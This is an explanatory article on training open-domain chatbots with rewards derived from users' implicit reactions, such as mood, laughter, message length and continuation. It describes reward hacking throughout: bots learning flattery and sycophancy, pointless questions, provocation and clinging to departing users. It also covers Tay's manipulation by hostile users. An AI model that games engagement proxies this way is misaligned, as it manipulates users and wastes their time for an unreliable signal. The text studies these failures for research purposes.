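# Users' implicit reactions as a reward for open-domain chatbots, and the degenerate behavior it produces

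## Learning from how users react

An open-domain chatbot converses freely on any subject and has no fixed task to score. Some developers train these chatbots on how people react to them, using signals such as the mood of a user's next message, laughter, and the length of a reply or of the whole conversation. This method needs no ratings, but a chatbot can learn to elicit those reactions without making the conversation better, by flattering users, repeating pleasantries, asking pointless questions, provoking arguments, or keeping users from leaving.

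### Why conversation has no score

Developers of a flight-booking program can measure its success by counting correct bookings. Small talk has no comparable measure. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, an account of Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce, point out that even conversation length means different things for different kinds of systems. They expect a web search to take one turn and a customer-service conversation to take three to seven, because people want to finish quickly, but they expect a conversation with a social chatbot to last ten turns or more.

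Without a score, developers first turned to imitation. They trained a model on a large body of recorded dialogue to assign high probability to whatever turn came next, an objective known as maximum likelihood. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) describes two faults in models trained this way. They often reply "I don't know" because it is very common in recorded dialogue and fits almost any question, although it closes the conversation down. They also fall into loops, as in one simulated conversation where two agents repeatedly say "See you later" to each other. The objective gives a model no reason to avoid either fault, because it measures how probable a reply is and ignores what happens afterward.

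The record also doesn't show which of two replies is better. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) notes that an utterance has many acceptable responses "yet no perfect response". Maximum likelihood training credits only the reply that somebody happened to give, even when a better one was possible.

### Policies, rewards and logs

Reinforcement learning trains a program on the consequences of what it does. Its vocabulary carries over to chat fairly directly. The state *s* is the conversation so far. The action *a* is the bot's next reply or, in systems that treat each word as a separate choice, the next word. The policy π(*a*|*s*) gives every possible action a probability in every state; for a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. The reward *r* is a number that arrives after the action. Training adjusts the policy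 so as to raise the expected total

E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum runs over the rest of the conversation, a reply can earn credit for something it leads to several turns later.

Li and colleagues wrote their reward by hand, as formulas that scored the bot's text for properties such as being easy to answer. The reward can instead come from how users react to the bot.

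Suppose a user writes, "I have to give a toast at my brother's wedding on Saturday and I've got nothing." The bot replies, "You'll be wonderful, everyone is going to love you!" The user answers, "haha thanks, you're sweet," chats for a few more minutes and leaves. A conversation log stores the text and the time of each message. The laugh, the thanks and the extra minutes are implicit reactions, which are things a user does while chatting that a developer treats as a judgment of the bot's reply. If the user had pressed a thumbs-down button because the reply didn't help with the toast, that would have been explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, as they do with votes and star ratings. To train on implicit reactions, a developer uses software to convert each reaction in the log into a number, for example by counting every "ha" to score laughter, and uses that number as the reward.

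Researchers differ on what they count as implicit feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to clicks, copies and skips. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applies it to follow-up requests, such as asking for an axis label on a plot, where the user says fairly plainly what the first answer lacked. Such a request carries much more information than a laugh does.

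### The case for implicit reactions

Advocates of learning from implicit reactions argue that users have to stop chatting to rate a reply, and few bother. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) argued that feedback by button "does not scale", whereas everyone who chats produces reactions. They wanted an agent "intrinsically motivated to produce positive reactions in its human conversation partner". These reactions also come with nearly every turn, which gives an algorithm far more feedback to learn from than occasional votes do.

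The other alternative is to pay annotators, which is expensive. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* for Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. They observe that contractors may have to rank tens of thousands of replies for each system, and that people find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they are. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, object to the judgments as well as the price. They argue that annotators assess prompts outside any natural conversation, so the data record the annotators' opinions in an artificial setting and miss what users want over time. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, prefer a deployed bot's logs because the people in them most closely resemble its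 future users and their reactions cost nothing extra to collect.

These points concern how much reaction data is available. The arguments that the reactions carry the right information are thinner. The 2019 and 2020 papers, both from a group at MIT, draw on the psychology of conversation, which holds that laughter builds solidarity, emotion helps people feel understood, and asking questions is part of listening well. Irvine and colleagues base their method on what they call a "simple assumption", that users who find a bot's replies captivating will talk longer and be more likely to return. That assumption needs much more support for a bot that people use for comfort or advice than for a company that sells entertainment, where long conversations and returning customers are close to the goal itself.

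### A reaction is not a judgment

Suppose the bot had instead told the wedding guest, "Pick one story about him that only you could tell, and stop after two minutes," and the guest had closed the app and started writing. The log would contain no laugh, thanks or further message, so this reply would score lower than the original on every implicit signal, despite being more useful.

Wang and colleagues put part of this problem into an equation. Let *Y\** be 1 if the user really liked the reply and 0 otherwise, and let *T* be 1 if the user is disposed to act on that opinion, say by copying the text. The log then contains only the product,

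*Y* = *Y\** · *T*.

When the log shows no reaction, the user may have disliked the reply or may have been content and done nothing. How likely users are to react also depends on the kind of reply. People copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it. A system that treats a missing reaction as dislike will therefore undervalue whole kinds of good replies.

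Under the equation, a reaction occurs only when the user really approves of the reply, since *Y* can be 1 only when *Y\** is 1. That may be roughly true of copying, but it is untrue of long messages, which Pang and colleagues concede may be tirades against the bot. Even real approval can mislead. Liu and colleagues noticed users praising models for going along with improper requests, and a developer would not want more such replies. Other reactions reveal the user's tastes and little about the reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, defend feedback found in conversations against the charge that it is mostly noise, but they set aside cases like the user who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards says that it should be vegan.

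Current systems differ in how much they account for this doubt. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) computes its reward partly from sentiment keywords in the user's next message, much as the early work did. *WildReward* (2026) is more cautious, and its labeling instructions count a message like "Okay, next question" as neutral unless the reply itself was clearly good or poor. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which deals with coding assistants, separately records what the user expressed in each message and whether it was fair, because users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions correctly.

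### Reward hacking and five behaviors

A reaction that stands in for satisfaction is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that a developer maximizes in place of something nobody can measure directly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behavior, and warns that the correlation can break down once a system optimizes the proxy. For example, people laugh more in company they enjoy, but they may not enjoy talking to a program built to make them laugh.

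Reward hacking means raising a proxy reward through behavior that doesn't serve the proxy's intended purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which is stricter because it requires that optimizing the proxy lead to poor performance on the true reward. A habit that merely wastes the user's time might count as reward hacking only in the looser sense, which is more useful for conversation.

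Ingratiation is flattery, agreement or sympathy that draws a pleasant reaction, as in the first reply to the wedding guest. Recent work calls much of it sycophancy. A bot may also repeat pleasantries, telling every user, turn after turn, how glad it is to see them, and people tend to answer good wishes with thanks. Needless questions raise the number of turns, because a question invites an answer even when nobody cares about it. Some developers have also rewarded question-asking directly as a sign of good listening. Provocation can produce the same signals, since an insult or an inflammatory opinion can bring a long reply from someone who stays to argue. The fifth behavior is holding on to a user who wants to leave, whether by pleading, raising a new topic at the moment of goodbye, or withholding an answer. Engagement-seeking is the general name for behavior that keeps people talking or coming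 back, whether or not they gain from it.

These names describe effects on people and imply no motive in the program. Training makes a kind of reply more likely simply because the reward calculation scores it highly. An observer cannot call a reply degenerate from its wording alone, because a question can show attention, sympathy can be deserved, and a lonely person may be glad of a longer talk. The observer also needs some evidence about the user's interests besides the reaction that training rewarded.

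### Tay and the choice to learn offline

A bot could learn as it chats, adjusting its policy after each reaction, but Microsoft's chatbot Tay made researchers wary of that. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular users. According to Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online*, some users found they could draw offensive comments from Tay with repeated questions and statements containing offensive words, and it was soon making sympathetic references to Hitler. Microsoft shut it down about sixteen hours after the launch. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company blamed a coordinated effort by users and apologized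 that Friday.

How much of Tay's behavior was learned from users is unclear. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning, and that some of the hateful tweets came about in this way. Either way, hostile users can steer a bot if strangers can change its behavior in public and nobody inspects the change before it takes effect. Both MIT papers cite a newspaper story about Tay when they explain why a bot should learn from stored conversations and pass tests before release, "lest it learn inappropriate behaviors".

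This is offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed log of past conversations which replies earn reward, without trying new replies on users during training. People chat with existing bots, and the developers clean the log, train a new policy on it and test the result before releasing it. For the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues collected 46,061 pairs of user input and bot response. They removed one-character responses, profanity and invalid inputs, which left 45,179. Researchers can also invent a new reward after the log is collected and apply it to the same conversations.

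The drawback of offline learning is that nobody reacts to the new policy while it is learning. A live user would tire of the tenth compliment, but the log contains only reactions to older bots. The algorithm also has to estimate the value of replies that aren't in the log, and its estimates can be very wrong. For this reason, the MIT group added KL-control, a penalty for straying from the original language model's word choices. Offline learning gives developers a chance to keep malicious users from corrupting a bot, but reward hacking can occur without malicious users, even when the log is clean.

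### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Theory can establish when a proxy is open to hacking in principle, but not how often real chatbots hack it. To find out, researchers have had paid testers chat with trained bots. This can show how a bot behaves with strangers and how they rate it, although someone paid to chat for a few turns may react differently from someone who came by choice. Comparing several reactions as rewards on one system shows only which signal produces which behavior. Simulated users allow long training runs and expose strategies that would be wrong to try on people, but people may not respond as the simulation does.

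Companies mostly watch product metrics such as turns per session and retention, the share of new users still using the product after a given number of days. These metrics measure use but do not separate enjoyment from compulsion, and without a comparison group they do not show how much the bot contributed. Randomized tests, which assign live users to different versions by chance, can establish that a change in the bot caused a change in the metrics, but those metrics may still measure only use. Audits and incident reports can document flattery or clinging in a commercial product, but often do not identify the training signal responsible. Determining whether people end up better off for talking to these bots longer requires studies of well-being, which have to account for the possibility that unhappy people seek out longer conversations in the first place.

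## How each reaction is turned into a reward

Two teams both set out to reward long conversations, but their rules for turning a reaction into a number give opposite scores to the same reply.

### Mood and laughter

In 2019 Jaques and colleagues measured mood with DeepMoji, a neural network that had learned from a huge collection of tweets to predict which emoji belongs with a piece of text. Given a user's message, DeepMoji returns a probability for each of the 64 most frequently used emojis. The researchers gave every emoji a weight, higher for cheerful ones and lower for unhappy ones, and defined the sentiment reward as

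sentiment = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₆₄*p*₆₄,

where *p*₁ is the probability of the first emoji, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on. They set the weights after observing how well DeepMoji detected users' emotions in online chat. A single number can't separate mixed feelings from no feelings. If a smile had a weight of 1 and a sob a weight of −1, a message that DeepMoji split evenly between the two would score 0, the same as a completely flat message.

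The sentiment transition reward uses the same scores but covers the whole conversation. It depends on whether the user's most positive moment came after their most negative one, because the researchers thought mood should improve as people talk. A bot can earn this reward by cheering up someone who arrived unhappy, or by upsetting someone and then apologizing.

The laughter reward is the number of times the string "ha" occurs in the user's reply, so "haha" scores 2 and "hahahaha" scores 4. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues added other strings, such as "lol". Taken literally, the rule would also count the "ha" in "that", "what" and "thanks". The program probably avoided this, since those words are common and the group reported in 2019 that laughter was extremely rare in its test conversations. Even without these false matches, the count misses laughter expressed with an emoji and scores a sarcastic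 "haha" the same as a sincere one.

### Length

Words elicited is the simplest of the MIT signals: the number of words in the user's next message.

Conversation length is harder to use, because it belongs to the conversation as a whole and training needs a score for each reply. The MIT group spread it over the replies with a discount. In a conversation of *N* replies, reply *n* earns

γ^(*N*−*n*) · *N*,

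for every *n* below *N*. With γ = 0.5 and ten replies, reply 9 earns 0.5 × 10 = 5. Reply 5 earns 0.5⁵ × 10, or about 0.31, and the opening reply earns about 0.02.

Neither MIT paper specifies which γ this formula uses, though both give 0.5 as the general discount for training. Whether the formula favors long conversations depends on γ. Adding a reply to a conversation of *N* replies multiplies the credit of each earlier reply by γ(*N* + 1)/*N*. With γ = 0.5, that factor is below 1 once the conversation has two replies, so a reply earns less the longer the conversation continues after it. The opening reply earns 0.75 if the conversation ends after three replies and 0.02 if it runs to ten.

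Training also credits a reply with the discounted rewards of the replies that follow it, but this doesn't fix the problem. If the discount is again 0.5 per reply, the opening reply's total is 1.5 in the three-reply conversation and about 0.18 in the ten-reply one. A low γ would therefore mostly reward replies for being near the end of the conversation. With γ = 0.99, the factor stays above 1 until the conversation reaches 99 replies, and the opening reply's own reward is about 2.9 in the short conversation and 9.1 in the long one.

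### Rewards that need no reaction

A bot can raise some of the MIT rewards without help from the user. The question reward gives 0.5 if the bot's reply contains a question word (how, what, where, why, when or who) and another 0.5 if it contains a question mark, so "I know what you mean, okay?" earns the full point. The researchers called this reward "easily exploitable" in 2019.

In 2020 they added the sentiment of the bot's own replies, as scored by DeepMoji, and two penalties for repetition. Each penalty is a count of repeated words, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and is made negative so that less repetition means a higher reward. One penalty covers repetition within a reply, and the other covers the whole conversation. The conversation-wide penalty should discourage a bot from repeatedly telling people how happy it is, but it also penalizes a bot for staying on the user's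 subject, since a long conversation about guitars will use the word "guitar" many times.

Similarity is a less obvious case. A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The bot earns a higher reward when the list for its reply is closer to the list for the user's message. The group wanted to keep its bots on topic, since most models of the time drifted off topic within a few turns, and in 2020 it added a simpler reward for word overlap. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues listed similarity among the rewards that depend on drawing a positive response from a person. However, the calculation compares the bot's reply only with the message the user has already sent, so a bot can score well by repeating that message.

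The other signals all depend on what the user does next. The total reward is a weighted sum of the components, and the list of components changed considerably between the two papers. The 2019 weights here are rounded to three decimal places.

| Component | What determines it | 2019 weight | 2020 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | User's response | 0.142 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment transition | User's responses | 0.142 | – |
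| User's laughter | User's response | 0.153 | 0.10 |
| Words elicited | User's response | 0.148 | – |
| Conversation length | When the user stops | 0.120 | – |
| Similarity of meaning | Bot's reply and user's last message | 0.138 | 0.15 |
| Word overlap | Bot's reply and user's last message | – | 0.15 |
| Question | Bot's reply | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| Bot's sentiment | Bot's reply | – | 0.10 |
| Low repetition within a reply | Bot's reply | – | 0.15 |
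| Low repetition across the conversation | Bot's replies | – | 0.15 |

The user's response accounts for about 70 percent of the 2019 reward by weight and 20 percent of the 2020 reward. Half of the 2020 reward depends only on the bot's words. To choose the components of the 2020 reward, Jaques and colleagues computed 30 candidates and kept those that matched users' votes, which eliminated conversation length. They then tried three sets of weights and picked one by chatting with the resulting bots.

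Which component dominates the reward depends on each component's scale as well as its weight. If a program adds up the weighted raw values, a 60-word message contributes about 8.9 to the 2019 reward, while a question contributes at most 0.157.

### Yes-or-no labels

Later teams mostly use labels instead of graded scores. They mark each logged reply as good (1) or bad (0) and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. The reward model outputs a probability, which developers can use to score replies that no user has seen.

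Pang and colleagues took their labels from public conversations with BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta. Each label depends only on the user's next message:

- **Replied:** 1 if the user sent another message at all.
- **Length:** 1 if the next message has at least *k* words, with *k* set to 5 or 20.
- **Sentiment and length:** 1 if a classifier rates the next message positive and it has at least five words. A looser version also accepts neutral messages.
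- **Joy and length:** 1 if the message has at least five words and a second classifier picks joy from a list that also includes anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and neutral.

The researchers added the five-word minimum because the classifiers performed poorly on very short messages. They also took such messages as a sign that the user didn't want to engage.

These labels were hard to predict. On data with equal numbers of good and bad replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the reward model was right 76 percent of the time for the 20-word label, 68 percent for whether the user replied, and 60 percent for the looser sentiment label. The team also tried counting all the user's future turns or words, but couldn't train an effective model to predict either. Much of what makes people write more or leave is evidently not in the text the reward model receives.

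At Chai, Irvine and colleagues used a label that depends on more than the next message. In a conversation of *N* replies, they label the last *K* replies bad and the earlier ones good:

*y* = 1 for replies 1 to *N* − *K*,
*y* = 0 for replies *N* − *K* + 1 to *N*.

A reply counts as good if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it. This definition follows the paper's written explanation because the two ranges in its formula overlap by one reply. With *K* = 1, the rule matches the "replied" label for BlenderBot. The Chai team tried values from 1 to 8 and found no benefit in going above 2.

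Chai's app also has a button that regenerates a reply. The team's second label is 0 if the user pressed it at least once for that reply and 1 otherwise. Pressing the button is close to explicit feedback, since the user wants a different reply, but not pressing it is much weaker evidence that the user liked the reply, because people can dislike a reply and carry on anyway. A combined label requires both that the conversation continues and that the user doesn't regenerate the reply. In a later version, the conversation has to continue for two more user messages.

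Meta's product team used a time limit. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of their signals, p(continue), is the predicted probability that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of receiving a reply. A classifier produces a score *u*, and the function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) converts it to a probability. Training minimizes the loss

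−[*s* log σ(*u*) + (1 − *s*) log(1 − σ(*u*))],

where *s* is 1 if the user did continue and 0 if not. If the user continued and the classifier had given that a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it had given 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The team built similar classifiers for thumbs-up, thumbs-down, "love" reactions and written feedback.

### Credit and blame for the ending

In the ten-reply conversation, with γ = 0.5, the MIT formula gives reply 9 a reward of 5, more than any earlier reply, and gives reply 5 only 0.31. Chai's rule with *K* = 2 labels reply 9 bad and reply 5 good.

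The two teams made different assumptions about the end of a conversation. The MIT group discounted backward from the end, which makes sense in a game, where the moves just before a win often deserve the most credit. But a conversation usually ends because the user leaves, and leaving doesn't mean the last replies were good. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people leave because the last few replies bored them, but people also leave for other reasons, such as having a bus to catch. If the last reply solved the user's problem, the MIT approach credits roughly the right part of the conversation, more or less by luck, while Chai's labels mark the solution as a failure.

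Some conversations end because the app cuts the user off. Irvine and colleagues plotted 531,044 conversations from one day in October 2022 and found a spike at 70 messages, the daily limit for users who hadn't paid. Unless developers filter these conversations out, the last-*K* rule penalizes the bot for replies that came just before the cutoff.

### Averages over sessions and users

Companies also need a figure for the whole bot, and the labels are often attempts to break such a figure down into scores for single replies. For XiaoIce, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, proposed conversation-turns per session:

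CPS = total number of turns ÷ number of sessions.

XiaoIce's team averaged conversation turns per session (CPS) over millions of users, typically for one to six months, to measure lasting engagement. The result depends on where a session ends. The team introduced a 30-minute timeout to make people take breaks from exceptionally long conversations. If a cutoff splits a 40-turn evening into two equal sessions, CPS drops from 40 to 20 although the user did nothing differently.

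Chai's mean conversation length is nearly the same measure, but counts user messages:

MCL = (|*C*₁| + |*C*₂| + … + |*C*ₘ|) ÷ *m*,

where |*C*₁| is the number of user messages in the first of *m* sessions. In practice a few enormous conversations made this average unstable. Half of the conversations in the October 2022 data had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 percent had more than 500 and 0.1 percent had more than 5,000. The number of conversations of a given length fell roughly as the length to the power −1.8. Irvine and colleagues blamed the undefined variance of such a distribution, but the trouble is more basic: with that exponent, even the theoretical mean is infinite, so the measured average tends to keep rising as more data come in.

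The team therefore redefined MCL to include only conversations of at most 100 messages. This made the number usable, but lengthening a conversation past the cutoff can now lower the average. For example, conversations of 10, 20 and 90 messages average 40 messages. If a new bot stretches the longest one to 110, that conversation is excluded and the average falls to 15.

Chai computes retention for one particular day:

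day-*X* retention = users who chat on day *X* after their first conversation ÷ all users in the starting group.

If 1,500 of 10,000 new users chat with the bot on day 30, day-30 retention is 15 percent. Someone who chats on days 29 and 31 but not on day 30 doesn't count. Companies often care most about retention, but measuring it at day 30 takes 30 days, and each user has to be kept on the same bot throughout. Chai used retention to compare finished systems and took its training labels from individual conversations.

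Meta split engagement into two measures. Nie and colleagues define breadth as the average share of days (or other periods) in which a user engages at all:

breadth = average over users of (periods with any engagement ÷ all periods).

Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once:

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement.

Depth leaves out everyone who stayed away, so it can rise when light users quit. If three people send 10, 10 and 1 messages, the average depth is 7. If the third person stops coming, it rises to 10. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

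### One chat, scored every way

An invented conversation shows how much the rewards from these rules can differ. A user asks for help with a broken printer. The bot begins by complimenting the user's writing, and the user answers "haha stop". The bot then suggests checking the cable, and the user writes "ok". When the bot asks, "What is your favorite color?", the user replies with a 60-word complaint about irrelevant questions. The bot then suggests holding down the power button for ten seconds. The user tries it, gets the printer working, and fifteen minutes later writes "thanks, that solved it, bye". The bot says goodbye, and the user doesn't reply.

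The table gives the score each of the bot's five replies would earn if the user answered promptly except after the power-button advice and never pressed the regenerate button, and if the classifiers correctly judged the mood of the user's messages. Only the question about color contains a question word or a question mark.

| Signal | Compliment: "haha stop" | Cable: "ok" | Color question: complaint | Power button: "thanks, that solved it, bye" | Goodbye: no answer |
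|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Positive | – |
| Laughter | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Words elicited | 2 | 1 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| MIT length reward, γ = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.5 | – |
| Question reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User replied (also Chai, *K* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At least 5 words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At least 20 words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
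| Positive and at least 5 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chai, *K* = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not regenerated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continued within 10 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The worst reply in the conversation, the question about color, scores well. It drew the most words from the user, earns the full question reward and is the only reply to pass the 20-word test. It is also a success under every signal based on continuing the conversation, because the user stayed to complain.

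The advice that fixed the printer fails two of those tests. It counts as bad under Chai's rule with *K* = 2 because only one more message followed, and under Meta's ten-minute rule because the user was busy with the printer. The laughter count rewards the compliment but not the advice, although "stop" may have been a real request. The sentiment score is positive for both and can't distinguish pleasure at being flattered from relief at a working printer. The sentiment-transition reward requires the user's most positive message to come after the complaint, so it depends on whether "thanks" scores higher than "haha stop".

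"Ok" scores low on nearly every measure based on the user's words, although the user may have just gone to check the cable. The regeneration label is the same for all five replies because the user never pressed the button. Requiring both a positive mood and at least five words gives the most sensible result here, but only narrowly, since "thanks, solved it, bye" has four words and would have failed.

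The session counts as five user messages toward MCL, including the opening request. If the bot had mentioned the power button straight away, the user would have sent only two messages, the request and the thanks, and the bot would have looked less engaging by this measure.

Nie and colleagues found related errors in Meta's real traffic. People often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the early clarifying question that preceded it, so the classifier learned to score wordy answers above questions that might have been needed. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good-nights are common, and the classifier learned to score flattery highly. Some classifiers relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, so they scored the latest reply too high or too low.

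The ratio of positive to negative labels also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could lower its loss by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the reply. The team kept p(continue) and the thumbs-up classifier as extra scores for choosing training examples, but decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

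## Why maximizing these rewards goes wrong, and what KL-control changes

Training a bot on scored logs to produce higher-scoring replies can go wrong for three reasons. The algorithm may badly misjudge replies that rarely appear in the log, the score may be high for replies nobody wants, or the log may hold so few well-rewarded exchanges that the bot copies them everywhere. More data would help with gaps in the log, but it would not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

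### Guessing beyond the log

The MIT group used Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward a bot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. For each step in the log, training moves the estimate toward

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all the actions *a*′ available there. Each estimate therefore rests partly on other estimates.

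When the log has few or no examples of an action, the network has little or no data for estimating its value. Extrapolation error is the error in these estimates, and taking the maximum makes it worse by favoring estimates that are too high. Suppose every action is worth 0 and the estimates are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. With eight actions, as in a typical video game, the highest estimate will average about 0.14. With 20,000 actions, the number of words in the MIT bots' vocabulary, it will average about 0.40. Training then passes part of this overestimate back to the previous word, and then to earlier words.

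A program that learns by acting would try the overvalued word, get a lower reward than expected and reduce its estimate, but a program trained offline can't test the word, so the mistake stays. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a task with an undisputed reward, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They logged the experience of one program that had learned by practice, then trained other programs on that log alone, with 50 runs for each method. Ordinary Q-learning failed when the log contained only expert play, because it covered too few situations.

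### A wrong reward and a narrow log

A wrong proxy does damage even when every estimate of it is exact. A bot that asks a question every turn has correctly learned to maximize the MIT question reward. *Correlated Proxies* makes the same distinction, attributing the problems of offline learning to missing data and reward hacking to a misspecified reward. In one of its simulations, self-driving cars were rewarded for raising the average speed of traffic, which normally goes with shorter commutes. The cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps stuck. The average speed had in fact risen, so a better estimate of it would not have changed the cars' behavior.

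A bot trained on narrow data can generalize badly even if the reward is sensible and the estimates for logged replies are accurate. Suppose most of the warm thanks in a log followed good wishes at the end of a chat. The good wishes were rightly rewarded there, but the bot might learn to offer them to someone with a broken printer too. Jaques and colleagues suggested in 2020 that their trained bots had generalized from too little data, and that this made them repeat themselves more than the original language model did. They reported no test of this hypothesis that varied the size of the log.

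In one conversation, an MIT bot trained without KL-control showed several of these faults. It asked a question at every turn, in garbled sentences that ran to the maximum length. It asked questions because the reward favored them, but the garbling more likely came from extrapolation error.

### Credit for the user's good mood

Almost any reply scores well when the user is cheerful. Suppose cheerful users' messages average 0.6 on a sentiment score and gloomy users' messages average −0.2. A compliment raises the score by 0.1 in either group, and practical advice raises it by 0.2. In the log, 80 of 100 compliments went to cheerful users, while 80 of 100 pieces of advice went to gloomy users, who had come with problems. The compliments then average 0.54 and the advice 0.16, although advice raised the score more in both groups.

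Q-learning can correct some of this because the state includes the conversation so far, which lets it account for a mood that shows in the text. But the MIT models discarded everything more than five utterances back, and some people's good moods don't show in what they write. A developer could instead score the change in mood since the user's previous message. That would remove steady differences between users, but a reply to an unusually gloomy message would get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

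This problem is worse for the length rewards. Under the MIT formula, a talkative user with a free evening raises the *N* in every reply's score, including replies the user only tolerated.

Implicit reactions also always come from the person who wrote the message. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that feedback favors agreement more strongly when the same person writes the message and judges the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. A developer who pays annotators can have someone else judge the answer.

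### The Way Off-Policy method

Jaques and colleagues developed Way Off-Policy learning to make Q-learning work on a fixed log of conversations. They started from a prior, a recurrent language model trained on movie dialogue and casual conversations from Reddit. They copied its weights into the Q-network and into a second "target" network, which slowly tracks the first and supplies the estimates of future reward.

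Each action chooses one word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Within a reply, the next state is the conversation plus the word just chosen. After the last word, the program adds the user's actual answer to the conversation and uses the target network to estimate the value of the first word of the bot's next reply. The user's answer therefore affects training through both the reward computed from it and the state that follows.

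The equations apply the discount at every word. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten words ahead counts for 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of its value. If the program implements the equations as written and adds the reward at the end of a reply, the opening words of a long reply get almost no credit for the user's reaction, and effects on later replies hardly count.

The method reduces overestimation with dropout, which switches off a random part of a network each time it runs. It runs the target network five times and keeps the lowest estimate. Suppose the estimates for a rarely seen word are 0.9, 0.2, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and those for a common word are 0.62, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59. The rare word has the higher average, 0.74 against 0.60, but the method ranks the common word higher because its lowest estimate is 0.58, compared with 0.2 for the rare word.

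An alternative, Clipped Double Q-learning, takes the lower estimate from two independently trained pairs of networks. This takes more memory and computation, and the networks would hardly be independent if they all started from the same language model. With dropout, five versions of one network can all give the same wrong estimate. Dropout also doesn't protect against a bad reward. If the log contains hundreds of pleasantries followed by thanks, the estimates for pleasantries will be high and consistent.

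**The penalty.** KL-control adds the prior to the objective. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a policy π and a prior *p* is

KL(π‖*p*) = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/*p*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over everything the bot could write. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favors things the prior considers unlikely. Training maximizes

E[*r*]/*c* − KL(π‖*p*),

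so a larger *c* keeps the bot closer to the prior. The MIT group set *c* to 2. At the level of single words, the quantity to maximize is the expected sum of

*r*/*c* + log *p*(*a*|*s*) − log π(*a*|*s*).

The log *p* term favors words that are likely under the prior. The −log π term favors variety, because it is large when the policy spreads its probability over many words. If the prior gives a word a probability of 0.01 and the policy raises this to 0.2, each use of the word lowers the objective by log 20, or about 3.0. With *c* = 2, the word must add about 6 units of reward to offset this.

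The penalty has since become standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same word-by-word penalty for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

**A softer maximum.** The group also tried Ψ-learning, a form of soft Q-learning. It builds the prior into the value estimate and replaces the maximum with a sum of exponentials:

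Ψ(*s*, *a*) = *r*/*c* + log *p*(*a*|*s*) + γ log Σ exp Ψ(*s*′, *a*′).

The bot chooses each word with probability proportional to exp Ψ. Since Ψ includes log *p*, the sum works as an average over possible next words, weighted by their probability under the prior. A badly overvalued word therefore has little effect if its prior probability is close to zero. In the earlier example, where random errors made the maximum 0.40 too high, this average would be at most 0.005 too high.

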